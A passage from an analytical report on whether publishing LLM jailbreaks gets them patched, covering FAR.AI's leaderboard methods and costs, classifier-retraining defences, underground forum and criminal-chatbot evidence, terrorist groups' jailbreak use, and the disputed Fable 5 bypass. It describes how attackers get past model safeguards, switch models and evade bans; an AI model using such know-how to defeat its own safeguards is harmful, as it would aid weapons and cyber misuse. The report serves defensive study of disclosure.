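Developers' own logs would be a better source. Piet and colleagues note that testing on real user traffic would be the most accurate approach but rule it out because of privacy restrictions. A developer could do the analysis itself, or let an independent auditor do it, and publish only totals. It would need:

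- the dates when the jailbreak first appeared in public and when the developer received any private report;
- the number of accounts using the technique each day, in any wording, for several weeks before and after publication;
- whether each account had used other jailbreaks before;
- what people asked for and whether the answers would have helped them do harm;
- the date of each patch, and what the same accounts did next.

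Tracking accounts is more useful here than counting prompts, because a new jailbreak also attracts people who already use others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 accounts use a jailbreak in the week before publication and 2,000 in the week after. If 1,500 of the newcomers had been using a different jailbreak, and 450 of the remaining 480 ask for nothing dangerous, the hundredfold rise in use has added 30 people seeking harmful help. How serious that is depends on what the 30 want. The 1,500 might also do more harm than before if the new jailbreak unlocks answers that their old one didn't.

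The analysis would also need an estimate of what would have happened without publication. Jailbreaks that finders reported privately and never published could provide one. The developer could search its old logs for each reported technique, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched Symantec's records for early uses of software flaws. Finding earlier users would show that attackers already had the jailbreak. Repeating the search for many reports would give a rough estimate of how often different people find the same jailbreak, which researchers have measured for software flaws but not for jailbreaks.

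Because finders choose which jailbreaks to publish, a developer would have to compare published and unpublished jailbreaks with similar reach and severity. It would also need logs from before each report arrived, which it may not have if it deletes conversations quickly for privacy reasons.

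## Tests of whether published jailbreaks get fixed

Outsiders can't search a developer's logs, but they can test whether a known jailbreak still works on a current model. The result shows whether the developer now has a working defence, which is the main benefit supporters of publication expect. It doesn't measure how many people misused the jailbreak in the meantime.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

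FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 with a test of four leading models. Timm and colleagues made the 1,000 random attacks described earlier from 67 techniques, a few of which FAR.AI had devised. For another 500 attacks, an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) chose combinations that tend to work, without adapting them to any particular model.

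The attacks covered five domains, with 72 harmful requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in three rounds. They first tried an attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). An attempt counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that the answer gave real help, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

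| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The totals and the $14,200 figure appear in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

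The expert's attacks did far better than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random attacks. Both sets used the same techniques, so the difference came from knowing which ones work and how to combine them. This fits the earlier suggestion that ranking the prompts in a collection helps novices more than adding new ones. Timm and colleagues left the names of the most effective techniques out of their charts.

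The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so they look low when many of the jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one reliable jailbreak, correcting for near-copies. Their estimates were $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing for either model.

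FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, but the stricter estimate is $206, the highest of Grok's four weak domains. The summary also gives a price of $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical results include no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. These corrections don't change the conclusion much, since a few hundred dollars is still very little.

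The $14,200 figure for the other two models is estimated rather than measured. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000, and a search at that rate would cost roughly $14,200. The same figure applies to Grok 4.5's biology safeguards. Because the figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model, it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

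### Why the same information led to different defences

All four developers could read about nearly all of these techniques, but two had no adequate defence. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably produce usable help in the five domains. A developer can meet it with methods that others have already described publicly and use in their own products, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and monitors that check its reasoning or internal signals for signs of a harmful answer.

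Publishing jailbreaks therefore lets developers defend against them but doesn't ensure that they will. Neither a lack of information nor a lack of capable models is likely to have held back Google and SpaceXAI. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies found only a weak correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, and attributed improvements in resistance to engineering investment.

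It is harder to say how much publication helped the two developers whose models held up better against the jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute this resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Some of these layers, such as a filter that checks answers for weapon instructions, can work without recognising the jailbreak technique. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have resisted most of the 67 techniques even if nobody had published them. But published jailbreaks are useful for training and testing such filters, and the developers may have relied on them heavily. To find out, researchers would have to compare published techniques with equally strong unpublished ones, and FAR.AI's few in-house techniques are not enough for that.

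A comparison of two versions of Grok hints at how developers patch. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. If SpaceXAI had patched the techniques themselves, they should have stopped working in every domain. It seems more likely that the company improved its protection of biology. Davies describes a similar imbalance, in which testers took five hours to unlock biological misuse and ten minutes to unlock other harmful content. Protecting a subject stops many jailbreaks at once, including some that nobody has found yet, but leaves them working on other subjects.

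The biology results are less certain because the automated graders missed a third of the biological jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the 75% threshold. The fall from ten to none is probably still real, since the same graders assessed both versions and some attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass the threshold, but some attacks may have worked without being counted.

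This problem is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. Reviewers read 100 responses each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

A developer could fairly object that the leaderboard counts jailbreaks of very different severity equally. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or more helpful than a textbook. A company that fixed one jailbreak yielding accurate weapon instructions, but left 50 that yield plausible but wrong answers, would have done useful work and still scored badly.

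But severity can't justify the whole gap between the models, because every request in the test concerned serious harm and the gap is between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. Earlier research found that jailbreaking made a model's answers worse, which would have made jailbreaks less worrying, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

The leaderboard also doesn't score how models respond to harmless requests. A model that refused every question about chemistry would score very well in the chemical domain but be useless to chemists. So the test can identify a weak safeguard, but it can't show that a strong one is worth the loss of usefulness to ordinary users.

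The test used only fixed prompts, and a good score against those is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks that adapt. Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to 2% of the single-message attacks and 11% of the longer ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 3% and 25%, and for Gemini 3 Pro the success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points. Against Amazon's Nova models, the longer attacks succeeded less often than the single messages.

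Newer models may resist jailbreaks better. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. But the safety company Gray Swan, which tests recent models independently, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

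### A jailbreak that stayed open for months

A more direct way to test whether publication leads to a patch is to try a public jailbreak months after it was posted. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) started with a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and report that many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to it. They then developed a broader version, which they say got past the safeguards of nearly all the models they tested.

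Fire and colleagues don't state how many models they tested or describe the test procedure, so "many" and "nearly all" could mean eight models out of ten or three out of four. They also don't report how often the original method worked compared with their own. Some models apparently resisted the Reddit version, and it would be useful to know whether their developers had seen the post and patched it or had just built better safeguards.

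Still, even a few vulnerable models would show that seven months of publicity doesn't guarantee a patch. The post also had a large potential audience, since one Reddit forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members at the time. Developers may have seen the method and left it alone because they thought it unimportant. Or they may have blocked only the original wording, which would have looked like a patch until someone rephrased the prompt.

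Fire and colleagues also contacted several leading developers privately, through bug bounty programmes and other official channels. Several never replied, and others said jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty and suggested reporting the problem elsewhere. One would expect this from companies that handle jailbreaks and vulnerabilities separately, but it means that someone could both publish a jailbreak and report it privately without getting it patched.

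The models in the paper are now old, and a method that worked on them in early 2025 may fail on all their successors. FAR.AI's results a year later suggest that the underlying problem had become less general but still existed.

### How one example can protect against many

Slow patching would be easier to excuse if developers had to see hundreds of versions of a jailbreak before they could block it. The *Rapid Response* experiment suggests that they don't. The best defence that Peng and colleagues tested worked as follows:

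1. The developer finds one successful jailbreak, for instance by reviewing conversations after they have taken place.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes new attacks that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 of these per strategy.
3. The developer combines the new attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts, which came from WildChat in the experiment, and uses both to retrain a small safety classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does.
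4. The developer adjusts how suspicious a prompt has to look before the classifier blocks it, so that the system refuses no more of the harmless training prompts than before.

The generated attacks let the classifier learn to block a family of attacks from one example. When Peng and colleagues retrained it on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar strategies and unseen variants. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped, though less consistently. Many of the generated prompts were failures that no longer asked for anything harmful, but generating enough of them could make up for some of this poor quality.

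The protection extended to unseen variants but was weaker there. Attackers kept about 1/16 of their original success rate with those variants, compared with about 1/250 with familiar strategies. That is still a large improvement, but a low success rate may be enough for someone who can send thousands of prompts.

A developer can therefore learn as much from a private example as from a public one. But the same results make publishing a single prompt look more dangerous, because an attacker could use a similar method to produce variations of it. Peng and colleagues used an open-weight model to write their variations.

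The experiment measured how many examples a patch needs but didn't measure how long patching takes. Retraining a small classifier on about 12,000 prompts should take hours, so most of the delay would come from noticing the jailbreak, testing the new classifier and deploying it. Peng and colleagues warn that fast patching works best when each failure does little harm.

They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all now well behind the leading models. Later work supports the basic idea under more realistic conditions. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained each week kept up with nine months of changing jailbreaks, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 shows that a developer can block a privately reported technique on a live model.

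### Comparing the quality of fixes

One measure isn't enough to judge a fix, because a fast fix can be narrow and a broad one can be short-lived. The table compares two experimental defences with two changes in commercial models. The last row covers willingness to write harmful persuasion, which FAR.AI tested without a jailbreak.

| Fix | Speed | Breadth | Durability | Harmless requests refused |
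|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained by Peng and colleagues | Needs one example; days not measured | 99.6% reduction for known strategies, 93.6% for unseen variants | Not tested over time | Slight increase |
| Detector retrained by Piet and colleagues | Weekly updates | Caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the data, but only 10% and 14% from two new automated methods | Held for nine months | 0.1% |
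| Biology safeguards in Grok | In place by version 4.5 | Biology only | Unknown | Not measured |
| Persuasion safeguards in Gemini | In place by a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmful persuasion | Lost in Gemini 3 Pro | Not measured |

Whether fixes last gets the least attention, and later models may easily lose them. After FAR.AI disclosed its persuasion results, OpenAI and Google made fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the FAR.AI newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI's test of the next generation, found that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused requests for harmful persuasion. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving and attempted it less than 10% of the time.

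This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since nobody had to trick Gemini 3 Pro. But the same thing could easily happen to a jailbreak patch. A software fix lasts as long as developers keep the corrected code, but a refusal that a model learned in training may be lost in a successor that is trained differently. A separate safety classifier should be easier to carry over, though the developer must still connect it to the new model and check that it works there. As a precaution, developers can keep every reported jailbreak, with variations, and run them all before each release. Timm and colleagues similarly advise developers to turn discovered jailbreaks into reusable templates for later tests.

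A broad fix doesn't have to make a model refuse many more harmless requests, because retraining can teach a classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones more accurately, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. A developer that responds to a jailbreak by blocking everything vaguely similar could usually have avoided doing so, but chose an easier patch.

### Are public reports fixed faster than private ones?

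The available cases don't settle whether published jailbreaks get fixed. In FAR.AI's pre-release test of GPT-5, testers got past all of the real-time safeguards and reported the problem privately. OpenAI mitigated it before deploying the model, according to the same newsletter. By contrast, the Reddit method in *Dark LLMs* still worked on many models seven months after it became public.

These two cases don't show that private reports lead to faster fixes, because they differ mostly in whether a developer was prepared to listen. OpenAI was working with FAR.AI, expected findings and had an upcoming launch. The person who posted on Reddit may not have told any developer, and an unsolicited private report can also go unanswered, as Fire and colleagues found.

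Changes in security rankings are another possible sign that publicity has an effect. In August 2026, the security company F5 ranked Grok 4.5 last for security and Claude Fable 5 first in its own monthly index (F5, 2026). A later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, ahead of some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. SpaceXAI may have responded to embarrassing public results, as supporters of disclosure would predict.

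There are other possible explanations. FAR.AI gave leading developers an unredacted version of its findings before publishing, so SpaceXAI could have learned about the weaknesses privately. The company may also have already planned the improvements. And "High" presumably refers to how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which can greatly affect how well it resists attacks. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of longer attacks was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on.

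None of these tests recorded all the dates needed for a proper comparison: when a jailbreak became public, when each developer received a report, and when each model first blocked both the original jailbreak and new variations of it. Outsiders could collect much of this by running the same set of attacks on the same models every week. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out and to update its attacks. It would have to keep some of the old attacks unchanged to measure how long fixes take and whether they last.

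## Where attackers go when a jailbreak is closed

A patch reduces misuse only if attackers lose something when they move to the next best method. They have four main options: reword the jailbreak, try another company's model, run an open-weight model themselves, or do without AI.

The best way to measure displacement would be to follow the same attackers before and after a patch. AI companies can do part of this, and they publish threat reports about misuse. But they choose which cases to include, and a company can't follow a banned user who moves to a competitor. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) adds that the companies generally don't release the underlying data, and that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Evidence from criminal forums, underground markets and interviews with former fighters is messier,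 but AI companies didn't select it.

### Rewording the jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample running to July 2026. Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks but became frustrated from late 2024. Working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. The methods people shared in 2026 were increasingly elaborate, and one required extra software and two companies' models.

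This is the best evidence that closing jailbreaks hinders attackers. Anyone can join these forums, so a jailbreak posted there is effectively public. Its life of about a week is far shorter than the seven months that the Reddit method in *Dark LLMs* survived. The two findings are compatible, because *Dark LLMs* covered many models and the forum users mostly wanted the leading ones. A week may also be too low an estimate, because people complain when a jailbreak stops working, while someone who has a durable one has good reason not to post it.

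When a jailbreak is closed, most of the extra work is searching, and it falls on novices, who have to find a new prompt every week. A patch that blocks the technique also makes more work for people who could have reworded the old prompt.

Banning the account adds less, because people on the forums actively trade resold chatbot accounts and often ask for help evading bans. But the sellers are unreliable. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams during 2026, mostly fake offers of access to Claude.

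### Another company's model

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking goes back to *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a report by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, as ASIS International notes. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says that Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members, who named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that interviewees described using jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts to get past safeguards.

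According to ADF Magazine, foreign trainers from Islamic State gave the group's members laptops, encrypted connections and accounts, and taught them to write requests that avoided the restrictions. The group therefore didn't depend on finding jailbreaks online. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* adds that members had paid subscriptions to several AI services, and that one faction had a 23-person AI unit. A patch by one company would hardly inconvenience the group, because it already has accounts with other companies and staff whose job is to get answers.

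That is an inference from how the group was organised. Having several subscriptions doesn't prove that anyone switched because of a refusal, and the group may just have wanted to compare answers. It is also unclear how much of the use needed a jailbreak. For example, fighters asked how to jump a motorcycle over a defensive trench, which a chatbot might well answer without one. The evidence consists of former members' recollections, and at least some of it is old. They began using AI in 2023, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, two years before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences.

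The claim about Russian criminals is much weaker, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name a group, a date or a model. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether those criminals changed provider when a company blocked them.

FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models when one refuses them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker tries several models and either settles for something less harmful, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds a model weak enough to break. This is plausible, but FAR.AI measured how hard the models are to break, not what attackers do after a refusal. If this is right, the cost of switching depends on the weakest of the leading models, which cost at most a few hundred dollars to break in FAR.AI's test. Many forum users say that DeepSeek has lighter safeguards than the American models.

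Companies could make it harder for attackers to switch to another company's model by telling each other about jailbreaks, so that all of them block a technique at about the same time. An attacker would then need a new technique as well as a new account. Sharing information about banned users would also help, although it raises privacy problems and wouldn't stop someone who buys accounts from resellers.

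In 2023, a forum seller offered to make fake sexual images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. In early 2026, users of Grok's image generator, a mainstream product with weak safeguards, could make sexualised images of real people themselves. Hughes and colleagues argue that the earlier paid market shows safeguards had kept out at least some people who lacked the skill to get round them. They suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well safeguards work. The same method could measure displacement, provided demand stays fairly steady. If a patch makes a service harder to provide, its price should rise, but if sellers can easily switch to another model, it should stay about the same.

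### Criminal AI services

In 2023, criminals began selling chatbots that would write malicious code and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services on underground markets and forums, along with 198 publicly accessible projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two mainstream sites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model.

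These products ran on eight models. Six were hosted models, four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and two from Anthropic (both versions of Claude). The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight models with no safeguards. Lin and colleagues also class the two Davinci models as "uncensored" because they produce harmful content without a jailbreak.

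The public projects relied almost entirely on jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues recovered jailbreak prompts from 197 of the 198. The commercial services were more mixed. Of the nine that the researchers managed to obtain, four used jailbreaks, four ran on uncensored models, and one, BadGPT, ran on GPT-3.5. (The paper's summary table lists one of the jailbroken services, EscapeGPT, as uncensored, but its text identifies the model as GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak setting.)

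Customers could have done most of what some of these services offered by using a published jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues report that the apparent developers of one well-known criminal chatbot admitted this on a forum in 2024, saying that anybody could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known technique. Since then, forum discussion of criminal chatbots has declined, and people mostly discuss jailbreaking mainstream ones. Publishing jailbreaks may therefore have taken customers away from these sellers without reducing misuse.

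In January 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. This had the same effect as a patch on anyone who depended on the models, and it ended three services: WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. Their sellers could have moved to an open-weight model, but the services were still unavailable in March, which suggests that moving wasn't worth the effort, at least for small sellers. This doesn't show that their customers stopped. Two other services had shut down because their websites closed, and four of the nine services still worked.

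Reporting the public projects privately had less effect. Lin and colleagues reported them to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023, but 150 of the 198 were still available the following March. They found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the removals. They also published 182 of the jailbreak prompts, creating a new collection.

Buyers looking for a replacement service also risked paying for nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

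### What an attacker loses with an open-weight model

Some attackers seem to have moved to open-weight models. As jailbreaks for hosted models became short-lived, forum users turned to sharing established jailbreaks for models that people run on their own computers. But these models need expensive hardware, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as slower and far less useful than hosted ones.

How much a displaced attacker loses depends on the task, so general estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months to a year are a poor guide to that loss. As a rough illustration, in 2023 Lin and colleagues sent each service 21 requests for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites, three times each. The table gives the share of responses that contained compilable code, an easily readable email or a working web page.

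| Service | Model | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open-weight) | 21% | 87% | 0% |

Someone who moved from EscapeGPT to FreedomGPT would have got about two-thirds less working code and no websites, but more readable emails (though fewer that evaded a spam filter). Someone who moved there from XXXGPT would have done better on both code and emails, so a mediocre jailbreak of a good model can be less useful than a worse model that never refuses. The three GPT-3.5 services all used the same model, so most of the difference between them probably came from the jailbreak and how the seller set up the service.

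These are small samples from old models, and compiling is a weak test of malicious code. But the general pattern probably holds. Any recent model can easily write a convincing email, so a scammer loses little by moving to an open one. Finding new software flaws is harder, so an attacker trying to do that probably loses more when cut off from a leading model.

Patching hosted models may do little to stop people from generating sexual images of children. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which abusers retrained models themselves to suit their purposes and remove the models' restrictions.

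The loss of capability is also temporary, because open-weight models eventually catch up. A patch still gives defenders time to fix software flaws or prepare for new kinds of fraud.

### Doing without AI

Criminals can commit much ordinary cybercrime almost as easily without AI. They already buy or copy ready-made scripts, and Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with these scripts. Skilled users found AI more helpful, mostly for routine programming that doesn't require a jailbreak. The forums contained no credible accounts of anyone using a language model to find new vulnerabilities.

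Lin and colleagues' tests of the 2023 services support the same conclusion. They tried 22 programs that the services had written to exploit two software flaws, and none worked. In a survey, people recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older ones written without such models. The services' main attraction was their price. The most expensive cost $199 a month, while one ready-made computer worm cost $399.

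Even state-linked spies may not depend on AI for their basic methods. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on espionage groups that used coding assistants mainly to run common open-source tools automatically and on a larger scale. Losing access to the assistants would presumably slow such a group and reduce the scale of its work, but it would still have the tools. The case doesn't show what the groups did next.

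Bomb-making may be different, because mistakes are dangerous. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) quotes a former commander who told Juelich, "Trial-and-error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A group that relies on AI this way would lose something important if every chatbot refused, but it would still fight. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI mostly improves the capabilities such groups already have and is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack.

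The forum evidence has a large gap because it covers communities that anyone can join, but not invitation-only groups or people who talk only in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed cybercrime elsewhere, tools and services would have reached the open forums by now. That argument is reasonable for methods that have been around for a while, but less reassuring about a small group that recently found a valuable method and doesn't want to sell it.

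### When police close attack-for-hire websites

Displacement has been measured better after police action against "booters", though this is only an analogy for closing a jailbreak. Booters are websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. Many of their customers have no technical skill, much like people who copy jailbreaks.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied what happened after arrests, website takedowns and other interventions, using the booters' own usage figures and five years of attack traffic recorded by honeypots. The honeypot data matter more here because they count attacks regardless of which website launched them, so the total would have stayed the same if every customer of a closed site had moved to another.

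Collier and colleagues concluded that interventions against booters work, and called this unusual. Widespread arrests and takedowns reduced attacks. Advertising and the closure of the booter section on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, also helped. The researchers recommended targeting the people who manage the servers, because their work is tedious, has low status and requires some skill.

The market survived the reductions. After a later study of a global takedown, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group wrote on their blog that it is probably impossible to eliminate booters for good. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) recommends pushing them back "wave after wave", and describes it as a success if booters become niche services for committed criminals and are no longer used casually by teenagers and gamers.

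Jailbreak patches probably have a similar effect, with casual users dropping out and committed ones switching to other methods. The Hack Forums result suggests that making jailbreaks harder to find could reduce misuse even if they still exist. Jailbreaks may also depend on a few persistent people, as booters do, since very few of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' data kept refining them for long.

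But attackers should recover more quickly from a patched jailbreak than from a booter takedown. A new booter needs servers, a payment system and someone to run it, while a new jailbreak is a piece of text that people can copy in seconds. Police can also arrest the people who run booters and frighten their customers, but patching a jailbreak doesn't put anyone at risk of arrest.

### Whether total misuse falls

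How much displacement matters depends on how the patch came about. In the example of ten people privately using a jailbreak, a private report cut their misuse from 2,400 user-days to 300. If all ten then switch to an equally effective method, the total returns to 2,400. Displacement can therefore cancel the benefit of a private report, but the result is worse than not reporting only if the attackers end up with a better method than they had.

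Publication leads to more misuse at first, since 500 users over the three days before a patch add up to 1,500 user-days. Even if all the newcomers then give up, publication does less harm than silence only if the original ten keep less than about 38% of their ability when they move. In Lin and colleagues' tests, moving from EscapeGPT to FreedomGPT would have kept about 31% of the working code but well over 38% of the emails. These figures are far too crude to base a decision on, but they show how publishing the same jailbreak could reduce one kind of misuse and increase another.

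Publication introduces people to jailbreaking, and some of them will look for another jailbreak rather than give up when the first one stops working.

A patch probably reduces total misuse by people who depend on other people's prompts, but probably does much less to stop organised groups with several accounts and their own experts. The first claim rests on forum users' complaints and the analogy with booters, and the second on a plausible reading of a few interviews. Neither is based on counts of misuse across all models before and after a patch.

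When attackers move to open-weight models, defenders also lose a chance to catch them. Hughes and colleagues point out that law enforcement can watch hosted chatbots for criminal activity. An attacker who moves to a private computer may have a worse model but is harder to detect. If the company has already identified a dangerous user, closing the jailbreak at once may therefore not be the best response.

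## Disclosure decisions of 2025 and 2026 compared

Anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide what to do with it before knowing who else has it, how soon the developer will respond or what attackers would try next. Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 differed in who was told and what was published. Amazon took a report about Claude Fable 5 to the US government. A well-known jailbreaker kept his discovery to himself. The UK AI Security Institute and an independent researcher each warned developers and later published their findings without the working prompt.

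### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, soon announced that he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained sensitive material on hacking and chemistry. He also posted what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed the jailbreak, telling SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the posted answers, that others contained publicly available information, and that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest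 safeguards. However, the Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as fact.

Screenshots can't settle the dispute because they don't prove which model wrote an answer or whether the answer would help an attacker. Anthropic could check its logs to see which model wrote the answer, but it has a stake in the result.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that they used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with flaws planted in it.

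Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the report. Anthropic apparently had it before the government acted, since an unnamed source told Axios that consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent, may have helped provoke the order.

The times in the table come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's later announcements. The Axios article relies partly on unnamed sources.

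| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
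| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

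Anthropic ties the order to the Amazon report, not to Pliny's posts. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* differs slightly, saying that claims from Amazon and another security researcher alarmed the administration. It doesn't name the other researcher, who may or may not have been Pliny.

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic wasn't taking the matter seriously. The source said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

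Anthropic replied, in effect, that the jailbreak added almost no capability. It said that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Moussouris went further and said the behaviour wasn't a bypass at all, because defenders need models to repair flawed code and test the repairs.

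Moussouris's last claim seems too strong. Fable 5 had refused a direct request to look for security problems, so the researchers did get around a safeguard. Anthropic accepts this but calls the case borderline, because it had deliberately set its classifiers to block some work that was probably harmless.

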